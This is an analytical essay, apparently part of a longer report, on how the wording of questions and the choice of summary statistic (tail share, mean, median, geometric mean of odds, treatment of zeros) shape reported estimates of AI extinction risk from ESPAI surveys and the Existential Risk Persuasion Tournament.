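In 2023, the same people answered the two kinds of question quite differently. About 1,230 gave 10% or more on the direct question they saw, but only about 1,020 did so on the outcome question. At least 200 respondents must therefore have given 10% or more on the direct question and less than 10% on the outcome question, in a survey that took about 15 minutes. Part of the reason may be that respondents had to divide 100% among five possibilities on the outcome question, but could give a single number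 on the direct questions. The result is still odd, because someone who thinks AI could cause extinction only after HLMI arrives should, to be consistent, give at least as high an answer on the outcome question, which assumes HLMI exists, as on the general version of the direct question.

A fair comparison needs the pooled share for 2023. The journal version allows a more exact answer than the earlier range of 44% to 48%, because it gives the share for each direct question separately: 47% for the general version, 51% for loss of control and 41% for the hundred-year version. Weighting each by the number of people who answered it, and using the more precise figures for the last two, gives

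(0.47 × 1,321 + 0.514 × 661 + 0.412 × 655) / 2,637 = 46.7%.

The table shows how much the size of the rise depends on which 2023 figure the reader picks.

| 2023 share compared with the pooled 51% of 2024 | Share giving 10% or more in 2023 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | 38% | up 13 points |
| Hundred-year version | 41% | up 10 points |
| General version | 47% | up 4 points |
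| Loss-of-control version | 51% | none |
| Three direct versions, pooled | 46.7% | up 4 points |

Only the last row compares answers to the same set of questions, and it shows a rise of about 4.3 points, a third of the 13 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the rise is about 2.7 standard errors, or between 2.2 and 3.2 allowing for rounding in the published shares. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though the evidence against chance is weaker than for the fall on the outcome question a year earlier. The calculation again assumes that the samples were drawn at random from one population.

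Portfolio does not report how AI Impacts divided respondents among the three versions in 2024. If more people had received the loss-of-control version, which draws the highest answers, the pooled share would have risen without any change of opinion.

The mix of versions makes little difference. If AI Impacts had divided the 2023 respondents equally among the three versions, the pooled share would have been 46.5% instead of 46.7%, because the general version's share is close to the average of the other two. A change in the mix could explain the whole rise only if about nine in ten respondents in 2024 got the loss-of-control version. The share also rose within the general version alone, from 47% to at least 50%, which a change in the mix can't explain.

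The same mistake is even easier to make at the 25% threshold, where the figures for the two years also come from different questions. About one in ten respondents gave at least 25% on the outcome question in 2023, and 26% did so on the direct questions in 2024, which makes the number of very worried researchers appear to have more than doubled. The 2023 interquartile ranges for the direct questions suggest a much smaller change. The upper quartile appears to be 20% for the general and hundred-year versions, so at most a quarter of those respondents gave 25% or more, and 30% for the loss-of-control version, so at least a quarter did. The pooled share of 26% in 2024 may be somewhat higher than the year before, but it cannot be close to two and a half times as high unless the 2023 shares were far below what these quartiles imply.

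Comparisons with other surveys need even more care. The audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, against 16.2% for ESPAI's general version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to likely causes including a self-selected audience, an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development, answer ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Any of these could change the share of people who answer 10% or more, and a single comparison cannot separate their effects.

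### Thirty-eight to fifty-one percent

The most widely quoted tail share from the 2023 survey is a range. According to the preprint's abstract, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lower figure comes from the outcome question and the higher one from the loss-of-control question.

Grace and colleagues had good reason to report both figures. Critics could have accused them of choosing the most alarming wording if they had reported only the 51.4%, while reporting only the 37.8% would have hidden how easily the answers change with the wording. In its post on X, AI Impacts says that it often asks about a topic in different ways for robustness and that "here we get consistent answers". The answers are consistent with respect to the broad claim that somewhere between a third and a half of respondents see a risk of 10% or more.

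This is less true of more precise claims. Part of the range is expected. The hundred-year version should get lower answers than the general version, because extinction within a century is only part of extinction at any time, and its share was indeed about six points lower. The loss-of-control version should also get lower answers than the general version, but its share was about four points higher. That difference is a little under two standard errors, so the tail shares alone are weaker evidence of a wording effect here than the means are.

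A range of percentages also looks like a margin of error. The preprint *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) refers in its abstract to "a non-negligible proportion (37.8% to 51.4%)" of researchers without saying that the two figures come from different questions, and DailyAI's summary omits this as well. A reader could easily conclude that the true share was probably about 45%, give or take seven points. The actual 95% margin from sampling is about two points either way for the outcome question and about four for the loss-of-control version, and the two intervals do not come close to overlapping.

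The journal version improves on this by putting "Depending on how we asked" before the range. Readers can then see that the spread comes from the wording of the question, but not which wording gave which figure, and a newspaper could easily drop the phrase. Naming the question beside each percentage would take only a few more words.

The 2024 pooled share happens to match the top of the 2023 range, which makes it easier to mistake that range for a rise over time. The 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey's abstract describe answers to two different questions in the same month, so they don't show that the proportion of worried researchers went "from 38% to 51%".

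## The mean and the weight of very high answers

Answers of 10% and 90% count equally toward the tail share, but the 90% answer adds nine times as much to the mean. The mean therefore carries information about very worried respondents that the median and the tail share leave out, and a fairly small number of these respondents can move it.

### The mean as an area

The mean is the area under the exceedance curve. To see why, draw each of *n* respondents as a horizontal bar whose length is her answer and whose height is 1/*n*, and stack the bars with the longest at the bottom. At any probability *x*, the height of the stack is the proportion of people who answered *x* or more, so its right-hand edge traces the exceedance curve. The area of the stack is the sum of the answers divided by *n*, which is the mean. If *S*(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*, then

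mean = ∫ *S*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *x* = 0% to *x* = 100%.

A threshold divides this area into two parts. The part to the right equals the tail share multiplied by the average amount by which experts in the tail exceed the threshold. In the invented panel A, three of the ten experts answered 10% or more, exceeding 10% by 0, 10 and 40 points, or 16.7 on average. The area to the right of 10% is 0.3 × 16.7 = 5.0 points, and the area to the left is the other 4.9. In panel B, four experts answered exactly 10% and none answered higher, so the area to the right is zero and the area to the left equals the whole mean of 5.8%.

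One expert's answer of 50% accounts for half of panel A's mean of 9.9%. If she had answered 90%, the mean would have been 13.9%, but the median and the tail share would have been the same.

The same cut shows roughly how worried the worried ESPAI respondents were. On the 2022 outcome question, AI Impacts reports that a quarter of respondents answered 0%, and the median was 5%. The area to the left of 10% was therefore at most 0.75 × 5 + 0.5 × 5, or 6.25 points. The mean was 14%, so at least 7.75 points came from the area to the right, which represents the 48% of respondents who answered 10% or more. Their answers must have exceeded 10% by at least 16 points on average. The table applies this reasoning to four sets of answers and gives the possible range for each, with some allowance for rounding in the published figures.

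| Question and wave | Mean | Share giving 10% or more | Average answer among those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, 2022 | 14% | 48% | 25% to 30% |
| Outcome question, 2023 | 9% | 38% | 14% to 21% |
| General version, 2023 | 16.2% | 47% | 28% to 34% |
| Three direct versions pooled, 2024 | 18.2% | 51% | 26% to 36% |

On the outcome question, a smaller share of respondents answered 10% or more in 2023 than in 2022, and those who did also gave lower answers. The mean fell by five points, and at least three of those points came from a drop in how far answers exceeded 10%, which the tail share doesn't measure.

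### Why the mean was three times the median

Grace and colleagues report a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points for the general version in 2023. Nobody can answer below 0%, so no answer was more than five points below the median, while the highest was 95 points above it. The distribution is therefore skewed, with a long tail of high answers that raises the mean above the median.

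Most of the mean came from a minority of respondents. If the quartiles were 1% and 20%, as the interquartile range of 19 points suggests, the three least worried quarters of respondents contributed at most 0.25, 1.25 and 5 points to the mean. The most worried quarter must then have contributed at least 9.7 points, about 60% of the total, and given an average answer of at least 39%. Answers in the 2024 wave were distributed similarly. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom*, gives that wave's quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. If those describe the pooled answers, the people who answered 25% or more contributed at least half of the mean of 18.2%.

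Very low answers barely affect the mean. AI Impacts calls any rounding of tiny probabilities to 0% or 1% "nearly irrelevant to the mean". Even if the quarter of respondents who answered 0% in 2022 had all meant 0.5%, the mean would have been about 0.125 percentage points higher.

The ESPAI mean was three times the median in large part because the median was so low. In February 2026, a survey asked leaders in AI safety and existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, so the mean was only 1.4 times the median. But the standard deviation was 24 points, almost the same as among the AI researchers in ESPAI, and the mean was nine points above the median, compared with eleven in ESPAI. The leaders were selected for taking these risks seriously,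 and none answered below 5%.

When answers centre on the middle of the scale, as they did among the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they have equal room to spread in both directions, and the gap between the mean and the median can disappear.

### Two questions that moved apart

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean on the outcome question fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the general version rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

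The standard error of the half-point rise is

√(22.1² / 149 + 23² / 1,321) = 1.9 points,

where 22.1 and 23 are the standard deviations in the two years. If just one of the 149 people who answered in 2022 had changed 5% to 100%, the mean for that year would have gone up by 0.64 points, more than the whole rise.

The fall on the outcome question is much harder to explain by chance. Answers between 0% and 100% with a mean of 14% can have a standard deviation of at most √(14 × 86), or 35 points. For a mean of 9%, the limit is 29 points. Even with standard deviations that large, the standard error of the fall would be 1.6 points, so the fall is at least about three times its standard error.

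The mean answers to the direct questions may have fallen modestly without this being detectable in the small 2022 samples, but they probably did not fall by five points. The mean for the loss-of-control version fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. The average change across that version and the general one, with more weight on the more precise figure, is a fall of 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.5. A five-point fall would be more than three standard errors from that average.

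The outcome question differs in that its five answers must add up to 100%. AI Impacts lists the 2023 means as 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, from the best outcome to the worst. Unlike the medians, the means always add up to 100%, so when the mean for the worst outcome falls by five points, the other four must rise by a total of five. Grace and colleagues report that the mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so the three middle outcomes gained more than five points.

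That pattern looks more like a move away from extreme answers than growing optimism. If researchers had simply become less afraid of AI, they would presumably have shifted some probability from the worst outcome to the best one.

The rule that answers must add up to 100% applied in both years, so it cannot have caused the change by itself. But it makes the outcome question sensitive to anything that draws attention to the middle of the range, as the new questions about everyday dangers may have done. The direct questions each call for one number, so respondents don't have to divide a total between extinction and other outcomes.

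The rule that the probabilities must total 100% also limits high answers within a single wave. Someone who would write 50% when asked directly about extinction has to divide the other 50% among four outcomes, two of them good, when the question lists all five. This may be why the two questions had the same median in 2023 but very different means.

Another possible explanation, though the averages do not fit it, is that respondents in 2023 thought HLMI less dangerous but more likely to arrive than respondents had a year before. They did expect it 13 years earlier. The outcome question assumes HLMI and the general version does not, so the two changes could have cancelled out in the general version. But the average risk given HLMI was lower than the overall average, which would make sense only if AI that never reached HLMI were more dangerous than HLMI.

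The gap may exist partly because the questions name different harms. The direct questions include permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. On the outcome question, some respondents may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad". But this would explain the change between the waves only if many more respondents read the question this way in 2023 than in 2022.

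### Answers of fifty percent

A person who says something is "fifty-fifty" may mean that she has no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, argued that surveys asking for probabilities collect too many answers of 50% for this reason. The Health and Retirement Study later asked some of the people who answered 50%, in a follow-up question, whether they thought the event was as likely as not or were just unsure. Many said they were unsure.

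Some critics suspect that respondents who write 5% have a minuscule number in mind. AI Impacts replies by asking what 10% and 50% would then stand for. Some respondents may write 50% without having any number in mind.

Answers of 50% would barely affect the median, but they can raise the mean considerably. Suppose that 10% of respondents to the general version in 2023 answered 50%. Those answers would account for 5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. If half of these respondents meant "I don't know" and the analyst dropped their answers, the mean would fall to 14.4%. If she replaced their answers with the median of 5%, it would fall to about 14%. The mean would still be almost three times the median, so this many "I don't know" answers would explain only a small part of the gap.

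If a respondent knows nothing and treats every possibility alike, their answer depends on how many possibilities the question lists, so ignorance alone does not make 50% the right answer. Such a respondent would give 20% to "extremely bad" on the outcome question, which lists five outcomes, but 50% on a direct question, which has only two possibilities. This is another reason to expect a higher mean on the direct questions.

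Nearly everybody in the published 2023 data answered both kinds of question, so an analyst could check whether people who wrote 50% on a direct question meant something like even odds. They probably did if they also gave "extremely bad" 40%, but probably did not if they gave it 2% or split the probability evenly across the outcomes. The analyst could count each group and recompute the mean without the doubtful answers.

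### What trimming would remove

A trimmed mean, a common way to limit the influence of extreme answers, discards a fixed proportion of the answers at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end of panel A removes the answers of 0.1% and 50% and lowers the mean from 9.9% to 6.1%. Changing the amount of trimming can also reverse the result of a comparison.

| Answers discarded at each end | Panel A | Panel B | Change from A to B |
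|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary mean) | 9.9% | 5.8% | down 4.1 points |
| 10% | 6.1% | 5.9% | down 0.2 points |
| 20% | 4.7% | 5.8% | up 1.1 points |
| All but the middle two (median) | 5% | 5% | none |

The middle 90% of answers to the general version in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Trimming 5% from each end would remove answers of about zero and answers between 70% and 100%, lowering the mean from 16.2% to somewhere between 12.4% and 14.1%. The mean would fall, even though equal shares are removed from both ends, because the distribution is skewed and the top answers affect the mean much more.

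The 5% trim would keep fifty-fifty answers but remove an answer of 90% from someone who had thought about the question for years. Trimming suits data in which the most extreme values are the least believable, but here the least believable answers may be those in the middle of the scale.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, to check whether respondents in 2023 expected the full automation of labour earlier than those in 2022 did. Some people had answered "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years, and the researchers entered these answers as 100,000,000. An ordinary mean would have depended almost entirely on that arbitrary figure. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so the catastrophe questions do not have this problem, and the case for trimming their answers is weaker.

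### The one-in-six claim

AI Impacts' 2024 press release about the 2023 survey gave the mean as a one-in-six chance (16.7%), which is a fair rounding of 16.2%. But the survey produced four means for something like extinction. The other three were about one in five for the loss-of-control version, one in seven for the hundred-year version and one in eleven for the outcome question.

The critics whom Scientific American interviewed criticized the survey itself, not its choice of average. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly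 because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggested that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, while people "keen to have their voices heard" would accept it.

Van Erven's complaint does not imply that the mean was too high. The loss-of-control version of the question at least names a general cause, and its mean was higher than the general version's. Dietterich's and Mitchell's objections matter more for the mean than for the median. If a few percent of the sample were unusually worried people who were keen to answer, the median would probably stay at 5%, where many answers cluster, but the mean would be too high.

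AI Impacts replied that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median, but their mean could still differ. AI Impacts also estimates an upper limit for the share of respondents from the AI safety community, using the 10.3% who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If this group gave an average of 40% on the general version, removing all of them would lower the mean to 13.5%, a noticeable but not drastic change. Removing the whole group would also overcorrect, since some of them belong in any fair sample of AI researchers.

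The more serious problem with "one in six" is that readers can mistake it for a typical researcher's view. On the general version, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%, so most were well below the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but omits the median for the same question, which was 5%. It then lists eleven well-known people's estimates, from Yann LeCun's less than 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Ten of the eleven gave 10% or more, compared with 41% of the researchers who answered the hundred-year version. Beside this list, 14.4% looks like a cautious professional consensus, but most of the researchers gave a lower number.

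Journalists also mislabel the median. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the median of 5% an "average estimate", which most readers would take to be the mean. Grace (2023) addressed a different misunderstanding, explaining that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

The mean is still worth publishing because it preserves the weight of very high answers, which matters when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely, and each respondent values it at her own probability of catastrophe multiplied by the harm. The average valuation is then the mean probability multiplied by the harm, however widely the respondents disagree. Using the median of 5% instead of the mean of 16.2% would make the average valuation less than a third of what the respondents' answers imply. A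 news report could say that the average answer was about one in six, although more than half of the researchers answered below one in ten.

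## Geometric means and the weight of very low answers

Whether a respondent puts the risk at 1% or at 0.001% makes almost no difference to the mean, but it can make a large difference to the geometric mean, which depends on the ratios between answers. Forecasters often combine probabilities using a geometric mean, usually of the odds. In surveys about AI catastrophe, its value depends heavily on answers at or near zero, which are the hardest to interpret.

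### The two formulas

For *n* answers *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the geometric mean of the probabilities is

*G* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

For the odds version, the analyst turns each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of those odds, and converts the result *O* back into a probability with *O*/(1 + *O*). In panel A, the least worried expert's 0.1% becomes odds of 1 to 999, and the most worried expert's 50% becomes 1 to 1. The table shows both calculations for the two invented panels.

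| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the ten answers, in percent | 250,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities (tenth root of the product) | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.0391 | 0.0472 |
| The same odds as a probability | 3.8% | 4.5% |

Both versions are higher for B than for A.

The two versions differ because the geometric mean of the probabilities of an event and that of its opposite don't generally add up to 100%. In panel A, they are 3.5% for a catastrophe and 88.5% for no catastrophe, which add up to 92%. Dividing 3.5% by 92% gives 3.8%, the result of the odds version. This correction is small when all the answers are low, but larger when some are very high. If A's most worried expert had answered 99% instead of 50%, the geometric mean of the probabilities would have risen only from 3.5% to 3.7%, while the odds version would have risen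 from 3.8% to 5.8%.

When answers are low, the geometric mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds behave almost identically. An expert who moves from 0.01% to 0.1% multiplies her answer by ten, as does one who moves from 1% to 10%. In a panel of ten, either move raises the geometric mean of probabilities by 26%. The second move has a slightly larger effect on the geometric mean of odds, because it multiplies the odds by eleven. The arithmetic mean rises by 0.009 percentage points in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

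High answers also have much less room to rise than low answers have to fall, since an answer of 50% can at most double but a low answer can keep shrinking. If panel A's least worried expert had answered 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of the probabilities would have halved, from 3.5% to 1.7%, while the arithmetic mean would have dropped by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reports AI Impacts' finding that the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Suppose the additional six respondents in every hundred would previously have answered 5% and now answered 50%. That change would add 2.7 percentage points to the mean and raise the geometric mean by about 15%. If six in every hundred instead moved from 0.001% to 0.01%, the geometric mean would also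 rise by about 15%, but the mean would hardly change.

### What to do with answers of zero

A single answer of 0% makes the product zero, and so the geometric mean too. AI Impacts recorded a quarter of respondents, about 140 people, as answering 0% to the 2022 outcome question, so the geometric mean is zero whatever the other 419 or so answered. The geometric mean of odds can also fail at the top of the scale, because a probability of 100% has infinite odds. Answers to the general version of the question in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%, so the calculation would require multiplying zero by infinity.

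AI Impacts publishes medians and means for 2022 but no geometric mean, and nobody else appears to have published one for any wave of ESPAI. Anyone computing one would first have to decide how to treat answers of zero.

The simplest way to handle answers of 0% is to leave them out, but the geometric mean can then fall when an expert becomes more worried. If nine experts answer 10% and a tenth answers 0%, the geometric mean without the zero is 10%. If the tenth expert then raises her answer to 1%, her answer is included and the geometric mean falls to 7.9%.

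The usual alternative is to replace each zero with a small positive number, called a floor. If a share *z* of the answers are zeros, *f* is the floor and *G*₊ is the geometric mean of the other answers, then

*G* = *f*^*z* × *G*₊^(1 − *z*).

With a quarter of the answers at zero, each tenfold cut in the floor that replaces those zeros divides the geometric mean by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Two such cuts divide it by about 3.2. Doubling every non-zero answer would raise it by a factor of only about 1.7.

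Using the same floor in every wave avoids part of this problem. If the share of zeros also stays the same, the floor cancels out when one wave's geometric mean is divided by another's. But if that share changes, the floor affects the size of the trend as well as the level of each mean. The next table shows this with invented numbers. The geometric mean of the non-zero answers is 10% in both waves, and only the share of zeros changes, falling from 25% to 20%.

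| Value used in place of 0% | Geometric mean, 25% zeros | Geometric mean, 20% zeros | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 41% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 58% |
| 0.0001% | 0.56% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Zeros left out | 10% | 10% | none |

Using the same answers, one analyst could therefore report that concern had grown by a sixth and another that it had grown by more than three quarters. The highest reasonable floor is arguably 0.5%, since a person who rounds to whole numbers and writes 0% presumably believes the risk is below that. The answers give no basis for a lowest reasonable floor, because some people who wrote 0% may think the risk is one in a thousand, others that it is one in a billion, and others that extinction from AI is impossible.

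### Why forecasters average the odds

The geometric mean of odds is popular mainly for combining several people's probabilities into one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the practice, describes someone who hears from one expert that an event has a 1% chance and from another that it has a 10% chance, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 to 30, or a probability of 3.2%.

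The main theoretical argument for taking the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose both experts learn something that they agree is five times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, each multiplies her odds by five. The first goes from 1% to 4.8% and the second from 10% to 35.7%. Combining these new estimates gives 14.3%. Combining the old estimates first and then multiplying the pooled odds by five gives the same result.

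The arithmetic mean fails this test, because it gives 20.3% if the experts update before their answers are averaged and 22.5% if the averaging comes first. Statisticians describe a method that passes as "externally Bayesian", meaning that from the outside the group behaves like one person who follows Bayes' rule. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, among the usual pooling methods, only geometric ones are externally Bayesian.

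However, the two-point gap between 20.3% and 22.5% has a sensible explanation. The expert who said 10% was less surprised by the evidence than the one who said 1%, so averaging first and updating afterwards in effect gives her 57% of the weight instead of half. Someone who doesn't know which expert to trust might well want to learn from how well each anticipated events. External Bayesianity with equal weights rules this out because it requires the weights to stay fixed as evidence comes in.

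Some evidence also comes from forecasting records. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The geometric mean of the odds did better than both the arithmetic mean and the median. A later comparison used about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and gave more weight to recent forecasts. The geometric mean of the odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. The differences are modest, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than changing the type of average did.

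Neither record is strong evidence about extinction forecasts. The questions had clear answers within a fairly short time, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The Metaculus comparison also used a scale that ran only from 1% to 99%, so it could not show whether an answer of 0.001% should have more influence than an answer of 1%. The treatment of such low answers is the biggest source of difference between the two kinds of mean in ESPAI. When all the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the methods usually differ by no more than three percentage points.

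Satopää and colleagues got their best results by "extremizing", or raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the estimate away from 50%. This corrects for a group that is too cautious as a whole. In the two-expert example, a power of 2.5 would turn the pooled estimate of 3.2% into about 0.02%. On the Metaculus questions, that power gave almost the same Brier score as no extremizing, and a worse score under a rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Extremizing would be reckless in a survey about extinction, where nobody can check whether the respondents were too cautious.

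### Why others average the probabilities

The arithmetic mean has its own consistency property, which is that it gives the same total whether the analyst merges separate outcomes before or after averaging. Suppose one expert gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment 9%, while another gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. Both put the chance of one or the other at 10%. Averaging the probabilities for each outcome gives 5% and 5%, which add up to 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each outcome gives 3.1% and 3.1%, or about 6% in total, but the same method gives 10% if the analyst merges the two outcomes first.

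This matters for ESPAI because its questions divide possible futures in different ways. The direct questions combine extinction with similarly severe disempowerment, while the outcome question has five categories. A geometric pool could give different overall risks depending on how finely the questionnaire divides the bad outcomes, even if every respondent answered consistently.

The arithmetic mean is also exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. If two devices look the same, but one fails one time in ten and the other fails one time in a million, a person who picks one at random faces a 5% chance of failure. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.03%, which is 150 times too low.

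The same arithmetic explains the worry that one confident answer could override all the others. If nine experts say 10% and the tenth says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 9%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. If the tenth says zero, the result is zero whatever the others say, whether or not she has a good reason for her answer.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that a respondent who gives a very low answer may have an excellent reason. An outsider might give an event 10%, while an insider who knows the facts gives it one in a thousand. If the insider had said one in ten thousand instead, a useful summary should presumably fall noticeably. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, but the arithmetic mean stays at about 5% because the outsider's vague guess accounts for nearly all of it.

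### What the experts would have to know

Each side's examples assume something about what information the experts have and how much of it they share. In the insider's case, the very low answer comes from private knowledge. In the example of the two devices, one estimate is right and the other is irrelevant. The argument about updating assumes that everyone sees the new evidence and agrees on its strength.

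When experts have separate pieces of private evidence, any kind of average can be wrong. Suppose two experts start from odds of 1 to 9 (10%), and each independently finds evidence that halves the odds, so each answers 1 to 18 (5.3%). Someone who combined both pieces of evidence would halve the odds twice and get 1 to 36 (2.7%), which is lower than either expert's answer. No average can fall outside the range of the answers, which is one reason for extremizing. If both experts had relied on the same piece of evidence, the right answer would be 5.3%.

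AI researchers probably resemble the experts with shared evidence more than the insider. A researcher may know things about her own company's models that outsiders don't, but the arguments about whether advanced AI will cause extinction are mostly public. If she answers 0.0001%, she is more likely to have judged those arguments differently than to know a decisive fact that nobody else has seen. This weakens the case for letting very low answers dominate, but it doesn't fully justify using the arithmetic mean, because the respondents may all be wrong.

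The best evidence on what happens when experts with opposing views share their reasons comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in areas such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, yet neither group moved the other very much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, particularly about AI in the long run. If missing information had caused most of the disagreement, sharing it should have narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence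 that supported their existing views.

It looks difficult to settle the matter by giving more weight to the people who have forecast best. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a later report by the Forecasting Research Institute, found almost no correlation between people's estimates of long-run risk and their accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Those results therefore gave no reason to weight either the worried or the unworried more heavily.

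The superforecasters' low forecasts were inaccurate on questions about AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. Across all resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports combining forecasts but doesn't show which kind of mean is better.

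### Answers that differ by a factor of billions

The tournament also shows how widely estimates can spread when people use very small numbers. Among 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Most of the 29 AI specialists gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, though two gave far lower ones. The median was 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the specialists.

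The middle 90% of estimates from the two groups together, leaving out seven answers of exactly zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%. The top of that range is almost 400,000 times the bottom. The next table shows how this spread affects the average estimates of extinction risk from AI and from nuclear weapons. It leaves out zeros and converts each person's estimate for 2023 to 2100 into a constant yearly risk.

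| Summary of the yearly risk | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10.1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

For AI, the mean is 22 times the geometric mean, so the choice between them matters a great deal to someone who wants a single number for the risk. But by either measure, the participants considered AI about six times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. A geometric mean can therefore be useful for comparing answers to two questions put to the same people, even when its value is hard to interpret.

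The zeros mattered less here than they would in ESPAI, because only seven of the 163 answers were zero, six of them from superforecasters. Each tenfold cut in the floor substituted for zeros would divide the geometric mean by 1.1, compared with 1.8 when a quarter of the answers are zero. Still, replacing the seven zeros with the smallest non-zero answer, instead of dropping them, would lower the geometric mean for AI from 0.0055% to 0.0023% a year.

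### When the examples change the answer

Very small answers also seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the experiment with the example of death by lightning, the tournament's organisers first asked 912 college graduates to answer in percent. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

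The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI figure is a 600,000-fold drop from 2%. These people are unlikely to have become that much less worried between the two surveys.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. People mostly see odds like "1 in a million" used for lotteries and other unlikely events, and percentages used for things like elections, so the format alone may suggest how large an answer should be. The examples may do the same, since several were extremely unlikely. A further test could show one group the same rare events as percentages, and another group everyday events, such as dice rolls, as odds.

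AI researchers who have thought about the subject may be harder to sway than the public, but even a much smaller effect would matter on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 2% can rise by at most a factor of 50, to 100%. In the follow-up survey, the estimate fell by a factor 12,000 times as large. That is a drop of only two percentage points, so an arithmetic mean would change little.

This is a serious problem for any geometric mean of ESPAI answers, because the lowest answers are the most likely to depend on the format and also have the most influence on the result. Suppose the quarter of respondents who wrote 0% in 2022 would have given 0.5% with one set of examples and 1 in 30 million with another. The geometric mean would be about 20 times higher with the first set, even though the respondents knew no more about AI. ESPAI has kept its format much the same between waves, which helps comparisons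 over time more than it helps the accuracy of any one result.

### Researchers and language models on a logarithmic scale

A logarithmic scale can be useful for displaying answers even if a logarithmic average is not useful for summarizing them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* plots the 1,321 answers that researchers gave to the general version in 2023 next to those of 241 AI models. The distance from 0.1% to 1% on its vertical axis equals the distance from 1% to 10%, so readers can see differences among low answers that would be hard to see on an ordinary axis.

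The study handles zeros by plotting every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis. This floor does little harm, because the plot marks the median, the middle 50% and the middle 90% of answers, which depend only on the order of the answers. The plot also marks the arithmetic mean, which the study calculates from the actual answers. The plot hides only how far below 0.1% the lowest answers go.

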